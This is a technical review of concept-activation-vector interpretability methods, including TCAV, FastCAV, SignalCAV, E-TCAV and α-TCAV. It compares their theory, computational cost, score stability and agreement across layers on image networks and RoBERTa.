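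The theorem holds again when the network is cut after tanh, as Aslam and colleagues do, and they point out that the same choice works for other models with non-linear heads. Implementing this cut takes some care because RoBERTa's code uses one dropout object twice, and only the second use comes after tanh. The later cut also narrows the claim. The dense layer and tanh are now in the part of the network that produces the activations, so the score no longer covers how they process a concept such as "insult".

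Moving the cut doesn't help if the output is non-linear. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, Wenkmann and Garreau use the cosine similarity between a zebra picture and the caption "a photo of a zebra" as the output. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the picture's vector, so the gradient depends on the picture unless the analyst moves the cut past that division.

### Exact importance for discovered concepts

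Fel and colleagues start from the same affine head and reach a much more favourable result. Concept discovery rebuilds a picture's activations as $\sum_i u_iv_i$, where $u_i$ is the strength of the concept direction $v_i$ in that picture. Passing this sum through the head gives

$$y=b+\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i,\qquad c_i=u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$$

The logit is a constant plus one contribution per concept. No concept's contribution depends on the others, so removing concept $i$ always lowers the logit by exactly $c_i$.

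Several established ways of measuring importance then produce the same ranking:

- Gradient Input multiplies the logit's gradient with respect to $u_i$ by $u_i$ itself. The gradient is $v_i\cdot w$, so the product is $c_i$.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the picture's strengths, then multiplies by $u_i$. The gradient is constant along the path, so the result is again $c_i$. Fel and colleagues print an extra factor of ½ here, which departs from the usual definition but leaves the ranking unchanged.
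- Occlusion sets $u_i$ to zero and records the fall in the logit, which is $c_i$.
- RISE scales the concepts by random factors between 0 and 1 and averages the logit over the runs that leave concept $i$ intact. This gives $b+\tfrac12\sum_jc_j+\tfrac12c_i$, which rises with $c_i$.

According to their Theorem 3.1, all four methods achieve the best possible result in two tests of such rankings. The deletion test removes concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of the remaining logit, where lower is better. The insertion test starts with no concepts and adds the most important first, so a higher area is better.

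Removing a set of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. If the set contains concept $i$ but not a concept $j$ with a larger contribution, swapping $i$ for $j$ lowers the logit by a further $c_j-c_i$. The best set of any given size therefore consists of the concepts with the largest contributions. Each best set contains all the smaller ones, so removing concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest is optimal at every step. The same reasoning applies to insertion. Fel and colleagues prove this using matroids, structures for which such a greedy choice is guaranteed to be optimal, and they stress that the proof depends on the last step being linear.

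Theorem 3.2 covers a fidelity test in which the analyst removes many random sets of $m$ concepts and computes the correlation between each set's summed importance and the fall in the logit. For the first three methods, the two quantities are equal or proportional, so the correlation is 1. RISE adds a constant to each concept's importance, but since every set has the same size, this shifts every sum by the same amount and the correlation is still 1.

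A zebra picture with three concepts and $b=0.1$ shows how the calculation works:

| Concept | Strength $u_i$ | Gradient $v_i\cdot w$ | Contribution $c_i$ | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.55 |
| Mane | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.30 |
| Grass | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.25 |

The logit is 0.1 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 3.0. Deleting the concepts in order of contribution lowers it to 1.0, then to −0.5, and finally brings it to 0.1. Ranking by the gradient puts the mane first, so the first deletion lowers the logit only to 1.5. When concepts are inserted instead, the logit after the first one is 2.1 in order of contribution, which is optimal, and 1.6 in the gradient's order. In the fidelity test with pairs of concepts, the fall in the logit has a correlation of 1 with the contributions and about 0.69 with the gradient.

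RISE ranks the concepts correctly but gives grass a positive value even though grass lowers the logit. Its values are therefore reliable only as a ranking.

TCAV does worse than the gradient here because it keeps only the sign of $v_i\cdot w$. Stripes and mane both score 1 and grass scores 0, so the scores don't show which of the first two matters more. ACE and ICE rely on TCAV scores, so their rankings at the penultimate layer would consist almost entirely of ties. Theorem 1 and the optimality theorems follow from the same constant gradient. They differ because TCAV discards the size of $v_i\cdot w$ and never uses the strength $u_i$, which is the only part of a contribution that varies between pictures.

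CRAFT's Sobol indices aren't among the optimal methods either. With an affine head the concepts don't interact, and the index for concept $i$ reduces to $c_i^2/\sum_jc_j^2$. That gives about 0.61 for stripes, 0.34 for the mane and 0.05 for grass, which is the right order. But squaring removes the sign, so if grass contributed −1.8, it would rank above the mane even though deleting it would raise the logit. The contributions also take far less computation than the indices. For CRAFT's 25 concepts, they require 25 dot products per class and 25 multiplications per picture, while the indices require repeated runs of the head with random masks.

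### Limits of the optimality theorems

"Optimal" here means the best ranking of a given set of concepts, judged by the logit rebuilt from them. The concepts themselves may still describe the activations poorly. If $e$ is the part of the activations that the concepts fail to rebuild, the network's actual logit is

$$w\cdot a+b=b+\sum_i c_i+w\cdot e$$

The last term belongs to no concept. If it were 0.8 in the zebra example, the concepts would account for only 3.0 of the actual logit of 3.8, yet all four methods would still achieve perfect results. For non-negative factorisation at the penultimate layer, Fel and colleagues report relative errors of 0.63 on EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 on MobileNetV2, two other image classifiers. Errors of that size needn't distort the logit much, because $e$ could be nearly orthogonal to $w$, but neither theorem guarantees this.

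The theorems don't determine a unique set of concepts either. An analyst could merge stripes and mane into a single direction, $4v_1+v_2$, with a strength of 1 for this picture. Its contribution would be 3.5, and the rebuilt logit would still be 3.0. Both descriptions satisfy the theorems, although the merged one doesn't separate stripes from mane.

The condition about logits applies here too. Removing a concept changes the logits of every class, so the removal order that lowers the zebra logit fastest may not lower the zebra probability fastest.

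### Explaining the head and explaining the network

Both sets of proofs take the penultimate activations as given, so they involve the weights, the concept vectors and the strengths, but not the feature part of the network. Suppose two networks have the same head and the same penultimate activations on every zebra picture, but one computes a certain activation from the stripes and the other computes it from the grass behind the animal. Concept discovery on these pictures would find the same directions in both networks, with the same contributions. The explanation would be exact for both heads, but the label "stripes" would be wrong for the second network.

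Even when the label is right, an earlier layer can have a different score from the penultimate layer. Let $s$ be the strength of a stripe detector at an earlier layer, and let the penultimate activation be $a=\max(0,s-1)$, with a positive weight for "zebra". Suppose $s$ is above 1 in 70 of 100 zebra pictures and below 1 in the other 30. A slight increase in $s$ raises the zebra logit for the 70 and does nothing for the 30, so the earlier layer's score is 0.7. A slight increase in $a$ raises the logit for all 100, so the penultimate layer's score is 1. Both scores are correct, but they describe different interventions, and only the earlier layer's score includes the effect of the threshold.

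The chain rule gives the general relation between the two layers. Let $J_l(x)$ be the matrix of slopes that converts a small change at layer $l$ into a change in the penultimate activations for picture $x$. Then

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=w_k\cdot\big(J_l(x)\,v_C^l\big)$$

The head's weights $w_k$ also appear here, but they now multiply a vector that depends on the picture. If the steps between layer $l$ and the penultimate layer are affine, $J_l$ is the same for every picture and maps a difference-of-means vector at layer $l$ exactly to the one at the penultimate layer. If any of those steps is non-linear, the penultimate score can replace the earlier one only to the extent that $w_k\cdot(J_l(x)v_C^l)$ has the same sign as $w_k\cdot v_C$ at the penultimate layer for most pictures of the class. Neither Theorem 1 nor the optimality theorems imply that the signs agree. Training could produce this agreement,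 but only measurements on actual networks can establish that it does.

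## Measured savings from cheaper vectors, fewer repetitions and the penultimate layer

Operation counts leave out constant factors, so an analyst needs timings to estimate how long a study will take. Researchers have published timings for concept vectors that are faster to compute and for the penultimate-layer shortcut, and two recent papers examine how many repetitions a stable score requires. Some of these savings leave every TCAV score unchanged, but when one changes the score, the analyst has to decide whether the faster result still answers the original question.

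### FastCAV and SignalCAV point the same way

With $\hat\mu$ for the average activation of all the examples, the FastCAV of Schmalwasser and colleagues is

$$v_C^l\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{x\in D_C}\big(f_l(x)-\hat\mu\big)=\mu_C-\hat\mu$$

Here $D_C$ is the set of $n_C$ concept examples and $\mu_C$ is their average activation. They then scale the vector to unit length. With $n_r$ random examples whose average is $\mu_r$, the overall average is $(n_C\mu_C+n_r\mu_r)/(n_C+n_r)$, so

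$$\mu_C-\hat\mu=\frac{n_r}{n_C+n_r}\,(\mu_C-\mu_r)$$

The fraction is positive and disappears when the vector is scaled, which leaves the direction of the difference of means.

SignalCAV looks different at first. It gives each example a label $t$ and computes how the activations $a$ vary with the label:

$$v_{\mathrm{sig}}=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\,n}\sum (a-\bar a)(t-\bar t)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, the bars mark averages and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. Let $t$ be 1 for concept examples and 0 for random ones, and let $p$ be the share of concept examples. The variance is then $p(1-p)$ and the sum is $n\,p(1-p)(\mu_C-\mu_r)$, so $v_{\mathrm{sig}}=\mu_C-\mu_r$. Labels of 1 and −1 give half that length.

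For the same examples, the two methods therefore give the same sign for every sensitivity and the same TCAV score. Aslam and colleagues list them as separate options and choose SignalCAV because it is robust to noise, but with yes-or-no labels FastCAV must be equally robust. Timings of FastCAV should also roughly hold for SignalCAV, and layer comparisons made with SignalCAV hold for FastCAV.

### Timings on eight networks

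Schmalwasser and colleagues timed FastCAV and SVM vectors on eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the 48 visual patterns and 30 random sets mentioned earlier. The patterns come from the Broden dataset, which has 120 pictures of each. They fitted each vector to 60 of these and 60 random ImageNet pictures, then tested its accuracy on the other 60 pictures of the pattern. They computed all the vectors on CPUs.

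The table gives the average time per vector over each network's probed layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Network | SVM time | FastCAV time | SVM accuracy | FastCAV accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 44.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 135.4 s | 1.1 s | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 269.6 s | 5.5 s | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
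| RegNetY | over the limit | 8.2 s | – | 0.90 | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.5 s | 1.1 s | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 69.0 s | 1.9 s | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| EVA-G/14 | 248.9 s | 4.7 s | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 301.6 s | 6.1 s | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

RegNetY has no SVM result because the full calculation exceeded four days.

In the abstract of their 2025 ICML paper, Schmalwasser and colleagues report an average speed-up of 46.4× and a maximum of 63.6×. These figures probably describe only the last probed layer of each network, because the separate timings for that layer give similar ratios after rounding, from about 33 to 60 with a mean of about 47. The figures can't come from the averages in the table, where ResNet-50 alone gives about 123×. The speed-up over several layers can therefore be larger than the abstract suggests.

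The absolute times are harder to trust. In a smaller rerun with more methods, Schmalwasser and colleagues report 2.9 seconds for an SVM vector on ResNet-50 and 0.016 seconds for a FastCAV. Both times are much lower than before, and the paper doesn't explain why. FastCAV was still the fastest method on every network. Ridge classification, which fits a linear boundary by penalised least squares, came second at 0.31 seconds on ResNet-50 and was more accurate than FastCAV on six of the eight networks. An analyst who cares most about separating concept pictures from random ones might reasonably accept the extra time.

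Wenkmann and Garreau cite the 46× as a speed-up over logistic regression, but the comparison was with an SVM. In the same rerun, logistic regression took 8.4 seconds per vector on ResNet-50, about 520 times as long as FastCAV.

### A time budget for one network

ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so testing 10 concepts after every block with 30 random sets requires 16 × 10 × 30 = 4,800 vectors. Computing them would take about 7.5 days with SVMs, at 135.4 seconds per vector, and about an hour and a half with FastCAV, at 1.1 seconds per vector. These per-vector times are averages over five layers, so the true totals would differ somewhat.

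| Plan | Vectors | SVM | FastCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 blocks, main timings | 4,800 | 7.5 days | 1.5 hours |
| All 16 blocks, timings from the rerun | 4,800 | 3.9 hours | 77 seconds |
| Last block only, main timings | 300 | 69 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

These totals exclude the passes through the network and the dot products, but they still weaken the case for skipping layers. Computing FastCAV vectors for all 16 blocks takes 1.5 hours, not much longer than the 69 minutes for SVM vectors at the last block alone. An analyst who has time for the SVM plan usually has time for the FastCAV plan, which doesn't require any assumption about how the layers relate.

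### When the cheaper vector matches the SVM

Schmalwasser and colleagues also ask when the two vectors coincide. They start from Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method of separating two groups, whose direction is $\Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_C-\mu_r)$, where $\Sigma_w$ describes how the examples spread around their own group's average. If there are equally many concept and random examples, and the activations of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, then $\Sigma_w^{-1}$ only rescales $\mu_C-\mu_r$, and Fisher's direction is the same as FastCAV's.

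For FastCAV to match an SVM, nearly every example must also be a support vector, meaning that it lies at or inside the margin, because the SVM's solution matches Fisher's discriminant computed from the support vectors alone. In a check with 50 concept and 50 random pictures, 79 to nearly 100 per cent of the random pictures were support vectors, depending on the network, but only 52 to 88 per cent of the concept pictures were.

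Equal spread is the condition most likely to fail. For example, a layer might have two activations where the concept and random averages differ by $(1,1)$, but the first activation has four times the variance of the second. The FastCAV direction is $(1,1)$. Fisher's discriminant gives less weight to the noisier activation and points along $(0.25,1)$, about 31 degrees away. If the layer feeds a linear head with class weights $(2,-1)$, the dot product of the weights with the FastCAV direction is 1 and with the Fisher direction is −0.5, so the TCAV score is 1 with FastCAV and 0 with Fisher's discriminant.

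The cosine similarities in the table correspond to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees between the two kinds of vector. These angles are small for spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, but they are large enough to change the sign of a weak sensitivity.

Correcting for unequal spread is difficult because 120 examples are far too few to estimate $\Sigma_w$ reliably in 100,000 dimensions. The full Fisher discriminant reached an accuracy of only 0.72 on ResNet-50 and 0.63 on RegNetY. In the same rerun, FastCAV reached 0.89 and 0.97, even though its simplifying assumption of equal spread is wrong.

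Either method can fail on a particular concept, even though this doesn't show in the average accuracies. In one case at a later layer of ViT-B/16, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the SVM was 95 per cent accurate and FastCAV only 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. They suggest that in such cases the two averages FastCAV uses are close together relative to the spread of the examples. Accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8 per cent of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate for nearly two thirds of those. It therefore makes sense to check each vector's accuracy before interpreting its score.

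### Does a cheaper vector change the explanation?

With GoogLeNet and the class "ladybug", Schmalwasser and colleagues obtained similar patterns of scores from FastCAV and the slower SVM method. In both, "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged", especially in later layers. The researchers also ran the discovery method ACE with each kind of vector. It found similar image patches, although the number of relevant concepts differed slightly, for example 22 with FastCAV and 24 with the SVM for the class "lionfish".

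For the class "police van", the top concept scored 0.88 with FastCAV and 0.78 with the SVM. Across three classes and the four highest-ranked concepts in each, FastCAV gave the higher score at all twelve ranks. That would rarely happen by chance. A plausible reason is that FastCAVs vary less between random sets, and a less noisy vector moves the expected score of a helpful concept away from 0.5 and towards 1.

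FastCAVs are much less noisy than SVM vectors. For ResNet-50, two FastCAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for two SVM vectors. SVM vectors resembled FastCAVs (0.84) more than they resembled one another. Because the concept pictures stay the same, a FastCAV changes only when the average of the random pictures changes. The SVM solver used here adds its own randomness.

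In Aslam and colleagues' test of neckties and non-blond hair, the choice of vector changed the conclusion at some layers. SignalCAV gave a score of 1.000 at all fifteen layers they probed across three networks. With SVM vectors, the scores at the last block of Inception V3 and the last two dense layers of DenseNet-121 were close to 0.5 and not statistically significant, so an analyst would have discarded the concept there. SignalCAV vectors vary less and give a clearer answer, but that doesn't prove the answer is right.

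SignalCAV scores had a lower average standard deviation than SVM scores in 11 of the 13 combinations of network and dataset. Both exceptions were on SCDB, a set of synthetic images of geometric shapes, and the differences there were small.

### More random pictures or more runs

Repetition is the other large factor in the time budget. The $1/N$ rule of Wenkmann and Garreau for the variance of a concept vector follows from a limit theorem. With fixed concept pictures and a growing number $N$ of random ones, a logistic-regression vector $v_N$ settles on a limit $v_\infty$, with errors that approach a normal distribution:

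$$\sqrt N\,(v_N-v_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

The proof assumes that the fitted vector converges, that the random activations surround the concept's average in every direction, and that extreme activations are rare enough. For large $N$, the vector's total variance is then about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, where the trace sums the variances of the entries. For a picture with gradient $g$, the variance of the sensitivity is about $g^{\mathsf T}\Sigma g/N$.

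They tested this with 10 to 300 random examples on image, text and tabular data, and on models that combine pictures with text. The rule held best for difference-of-means vectors. At an early stage of ResNet-50, their fitted variance curve is $7.24/N+0.011$, so going from 10 to 300 pictures removes about 95 per cent of the variance. For SVM vectors trained by gradient descent, the default in the original TCAV code, the curve is $3.01/N+0.488$. The same increase removes only 37 per cent, so extra random pictures are a poor use of computation for an analyst who keeps the default.

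The scores may still be unstable. With logistic regression, the fitted variance of the TCAV scores at the same stage of ResNet-50 levels off at 0.0013, a standard deviation of about 0.04. At a layer of the language model BERT, it levels off at 0.023, a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is enough to turn a score of 0.7 into 0.55. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau largely to borderline points, but it also depends on the method used to compute the vectors. Difference-of-means vectors at the same BERT layer gave a fitted curve with practically no plateau.

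They recommend a difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows if the analyst needs a stable vector, for example to steer a model. If the analyst needs a stable score instead, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of examples each, because averaging $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$. In a test with a total of 2,000 random pictures, the average score became more stable as they divided the pictures into more sets.

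Dividing the sample makes the average more reproducible, but it also leaves fewer examples for each vector, which moves the expected score towards 0.5.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion: spend the whole sample on one vector and change the score instead. Where ordinary TCAV counts each picture as 1 or 0, their α-TCAV gives partial credit:

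$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity of the $i$-th of $m$ class pictures, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation that $S_i$ would have if the analyst drew new examples and recomputed the vector, and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A picture with zero sensitivity counts as one half, and one whose sensitivity is far above the noise counts as nearly 1. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score rises between these cases, and $\alpha=\kappa/\tau_i$ is the steepness for picture $i$. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the formula becomes ordinary TCAV.

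With $\kappa=1$, each term is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, if all values seemed equally plausible beforehand. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ separate vectors, but about a third less variance.

Both interpretations assume the normal model of the sensitivities described earlier, which Wenkmann and Garreau's limit theorem supports for large samples. The guarantee for whole classes also assumes that the vector's covariance is known, although in practice the analyst has to estimate it.

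The earlier example with $\mu/\sigma=0.05$ shows what each option does. For one picture and a budget of 400 examples, the formulas of Schnoor and colleagues give these values:

| Method | Expected score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, one vector from 400 examples | 0.84 | 0.133 |
| Sign, average of four vectors from 100 examples each | 0.69 | 0.053 |
| Smooth, one vector, $\kappa=1/\sqrt3$ | 0.69 | 0.032 |
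| Smooth, one vector, $\kappa=1$ | 0.76 | 0.056 |

The two papers' recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Several runs give more stable results than one if the analyst keeps the sign-based score, but a single vector can work better if the analyst is willing to change the score.

The gain from using one vector is mostly statistical, and the time savings are limited. To compute a difference of means, the program adds up 400 lists of activations whether or not they are divided into four groups. Under the operation counts for an exact SVM, one fit to all 400 examples takes four times as long as four fits to 100 examples each. Using one vector requires fewer dot products between gradients and vectors, but the program also has to estimate $\tau_i$ for each picture.

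At the penultimate layer, all class pictures have the same gradient, and therefore the same $S_i/\tau_i$. The smooth score is then a single value of $\Phi$, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=1$, it measures confidence in the sign of $w_k\cdot v_C$. Like an average over random sets, it approaches 0 or 1 as the sample grows, so it doesn't measure importance any more than the score it replaces does.

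### What happened on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. They kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and trained a non-linear head on them three times. For ten attributes and ten species, they computed difference-of-means vectors from 40, 160 or 400 examples and redrew each sample 250 times. The comparison method averaged over five vectors.

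The smooth score with $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$ had the lowest variance and closely followed the averaged score, as the theory predicts. It therefore makes results more reproducible while leaving the ranking of concepts almost unchanged.

To judge accuracy, they used as a reference the signs obtained from a more precise vector computed on separate photographs. They built a pooled version from all the birds with and without an attribute, and a balanced version by comparing birds within each species before averaging over species. The two versions often differed considerably in how many pictures respond positively, because an attribute such as a wing colour is much more common in some species than in others. With the pooled reference, $\kappa=1$ gave the most accurate probabilities, while the more cautious setting was generally better with the balanced one. The analyst's choice of comparison pictures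 could matter more than the score's treatment of noise.

The test of these probabilities included only pictures with a clear reference sign, meaning at least 2.576 standard errors from zero. This is sensible, since an unclear sign can't serve as a correct answer, but it leaves out the nearly neutral pictures for which the smooth score was designed.

### Timings of the penultimate-layer shortcut

Aslam and colleagues measured how much time E-TCAV saves by computing the score at the penultimate layer with a single dot product per vector. They ran E-TCAV and ordinary TCAV on the celebrity photographs, using the same classifier and hardware. The table shows the reduction in total run time compared with ordinary TCAV at the layer named in each column.

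| Network | Three layers of the final block | Pooled layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.5–31.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.0–23.5% | 18.0% |
| Inception V3 | 28.5–29.3% | 16.4% |

A reduction of 12.5 per cent makes the procedure about 1.14 times as fast, and one of 31.9 per cent makes it about 1.47 times as fast. Both speed-ups are modest compared with those described in the abstract, which are "linearly scaling" with the size of the network and the number of class images.

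Most of the gap comes from work that E-TCAV does not remove. At the pooled layer, both methods fit the same vectors to the same activations, and E-TCAV removes only the passes over the class pictures and most of the dot products. If these take $q$ seconds per class picture and everything else takes $r$ seconds, ordinary TCAV takes $1+Nq/r$ times as long as E-TCAV for $N$ class pictures. The pooled-layer results imply that $Nq/r$ was only between 0.20 and 0.31. The remaining time includes the vector fits and the passes over the concept and random pictures. There may have been many of these passes, since one concept set and 30 random sets of 200 pictures each would require 6,200.

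The ratio grows linearly but slowly with the number of class pictures. If 100 pictures account for 20 seconds of a 100-second run, E-TCAV is 1.25 times as fast. With 1,000 pictures it would be 3.5 times as fast. A larger network, by contrast, also slows the passes over the concept and random pictures, so $r$ grows along with $q$. Aslam and colleagues support the claim about network size with a plot of the seconds saved, but the seconds saved can increase steadily while the ratio hardly changes.

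The timings also appear noisy. For ResNet-50, the reductions imply that ordinary TCAV took about 14 per cent longer than E-TCAV at the last block but 31 per cent longer at the pooled layer. The gap should be larger at the last block, because vectors there have 49 times as many entries. The paper gives no error margins for the timings. It is an unfinished preprint that cites its wall-clock plot as "Fig. TODO", and its complexity formulas appear to mix up layer dimensions, as already described.

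Theorem 1 shows that, at the pooled layer, E-TCAV changes only the run time, so there's no reason to run the passes there. For the earlier blocks, the time saved comes partly from not testing them at all. An analyst who would otherwise have tested all four of ResNet-50's layers separately would save much more time than the percentages suggest, because the four ordinary runs together take about 5.4 times as long as one E-TCAV run. However, three of the four scores would then be predicted rather than measured.

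## Do other layers give the same answer as the penultimate one?

Predicting the scores of earlier layers saves time only if the predictions are right. Two studies that compared layers give conflicting advice, although their results conflict less. Nicolson and colleagues studied layers within image networks and concluded that analysts should test several. Aslam and colleagues used a different measure and concluded that the penultimate layer can stand in for the last five.

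### When two vectors are equivalent

Nicolson and colleagues begin with the concept vectors, not the scores. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations at layer $l_1$ into those at a later layer $l_2$. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the two layers,

$$f(a_1+v_1)=a_2+v_2$$

Adding "striped" at the earlier layer and running the network forward to the later layer must give the same activations as adding "striped" there directly. The rest of the network then receives identical numbers, so both additions change the output by the same amount.

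Nicolson and colleagues prove that this condition can hold everywhere only if $f$ is a linear map plus a constant, or that sum plus a periodic function that repeats after exactly one step of $v_1$. They consider the periodic case unlikely in a trained network. For a linear map $M$, the only vector consistent with $v_1$ is $Mv_1$.

ReLU, a common non-linear step that replaces negative activations with zero, breaks the condition. Suppose $v_1$ raises one activation by 1. The output of ReLU then rises by 1 if the activation was 2, by 0.6 if it was −0.4, and not at all if it was −3, so no single $v_2$ can match all three changes.

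The proof assumes that activations can take any value. If an activation stays positive for all the pictures an analyst cares about, ReLU leaves it unchanged and causes no inconsistency. TCAV also requires much less than consistency, because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Two inconsistent vectors can therefore have identical TCAV scores, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

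### Stripes in ResNet-50

To measure how far real vectors fall short, Nicolson and colleagues use the consistency error, $\lVert f(a_1+v_1)-(a_2+v_2)\rVert$, which is zero for a consistent pair. They scaled both steps to about 1 per cent of the average length of the layer's activations, so that the altered activations stayed realistic. For the penultimate convolutional block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they took a "striped" CAV from one layer and compared several candidates for its partner in the next:

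- An ordinary "striped" CAV had a nonzero error.
- CAVs fitted to random pictures had a larger error, so the ordinary vectors do share something across layers.
- A vector optimised to minimise the error did better than the ordinary CAV but never reached zero. Optimisation from different starting points ended at nearly the same error, which suggests that no consistent partner exists.

Varying the length of the second step didn't reduce the minimum error much either. The mismatch is therefore mainly one of direction.

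### Layers with opposite scores

The mismatch sometimes carries over to the TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares" on Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. The score was above the null at one layer and below it at the next, although linear classifiers could identify shapes from every layer tested with more than 93 per cent accuracy. A cross is not a square, so the negative influence found at the later layer makes more sense.

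In ResNet-50, "striped" raised the tiger and leopard logits at layer4.1, but tests at earlier layers suggested that the two classes were insensitive to stripes. An analyst who tested only one layer could have reached either conclusion. CAV accuracy was above 96 per cent at every layer tested, so it would not have revealed the disagreement.

The melanoma network's layers also gave contradictory results. The score for "ruler" was above the null at layer3.4 and below it at layer4.2, and the CAV accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point.

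Nicolson and colleagues also estimate how common such conflicts are. For each concept and class, let $q$ be the share of layers whose score lies above the null, counting only statistically significant scores. Their layer consistency score is $|2q-1|$, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the null and 0 if they split evenly. If seven of eight layers fall on one side, the score is 0.75.

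| Data | Concept–class pairs | Mean consistency score | Pairs scoring 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 690 | 0.841 | 23% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 96 | 0.868 | 14% |

A mean score of 0.868 corresponds to about 93 per cent of the layers giving the majority answer. Contradictions are therefore uncommon, but in 14 per cent of the ImageNet pairs at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite answer. The score compares all layers with one another and excludes the final block, so it doesn't show how well the penultimate layer predicts the rest.

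### Different parts of a concept, or a badly placed vector

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different components of the same concept. As evidence, they start from random noise and adjust the image until its activations point strongly along a CAV. For the concept "car", the early layers of ResNet-50 produce square, box-like shapes and nothing recognisable as a car, while the later layers produce whole sections of cars. If they are right, a test of "car" at an early layer is a test of box-like shapes, and two contradictory scores can both be correct because they measure different things.

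*Probing the Probes* (2025) computes TCAV scores for the concept "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet-50 and also finds that they depend heavily on the layer. It attributes this instead to poor concept alignment, meaning that a vector can separate the dog pictures from the others without representing dogs. If that is right, at least one of the contradictory scores is wrong.

Both explanations fit the high CAV accuracies, and both could be true of the same network. If the layers represent different components, the penultimate-layer shortcut will not recover the earlier layer's score, however good its vector is. But if some vectors are badly aligned, better concept pictures or a better way of computing the vectors might make the scores agree.

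### One number for layer agreement

Aslam and colleagues compare scores directly. For a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a concept is present at a layer if its TCAV score is above $\alpha$. Two layers agree at that threshold if the concept is present at both or absent at both. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the layers disagree only for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, so they agree over 70 per cent of the range.

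For general scores $T_1$ and $T_2$, the concept is present at both layers for thresholds below the smaller score and absent at both for thresholds from the larger score upwards. Adding the lengths of these two ranges gives

$$\min(T_1,T_2)+\big(1-\max(T_1,T_2)\big)=1-|T_1-T_2|$$

Averaging over a set $\mathcal C$ of concepts gives the layer agreement between an earlier layer $l$ and the penultimate layer $p$:

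$$\bar A(l,p)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\big|T_{c,l}-T_{c,p}\big|$$

The analyst no longer has to choose a threshold. The result is one minus the mean absolute difference between the two layers' scores.

### Results on four networks and five datasets

Aslam and colleagues report results for 28 concepts and 50 combinations of class and concept. They tested three image networks on four datasets and RoBERTa on a fifth:

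- In the celebrity photographs, they tested baldness, moustaches, lipstick and neckties on networks that classify gender, and neckties on networks that classify hair colour.
- In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, they tested eight features of moles on networks that detect melanoma.
- In the synthetic set SCDB, they tested ten geometric shapes.
- In ImageNet, they tested only stripes, for zebras, lions, leopards and tigers.
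- In comments from Wikipedia, they tested "insult", "obscene" and "neutral" on a model that detects toxic text.

The table shows how closely five earlier layers agree with the penultimate one when the concept vector is SignalCAV, a difference-of-means vector. Layer 1 is the nearest to the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, layers 1 to 3 form the final block, and layers 4 and 5 belong to the block before it.

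| Network | Data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | Celebrities | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | ISIC | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.720 |
| | SCDB | 0.963 | 0.843 | 0.784 | 0.237 | 0.257 |
| | ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.787 | 0.438 | 0.665 |
| ResNet-50 | Celebrities | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | ISIC | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
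| | SCDB | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.804 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| | ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.631 | 0.352 | 0.244 |
| DenseNet-121 | Celebrities | 0.200 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.529 | 1.000 |
| | ISIC | 0.896 | 0.548 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.947 |
| | SCDB | 0.935 | 0.929 | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.877 |
| | ImageNet | 0.975 | 0.744 | 0.950 | 0.705 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

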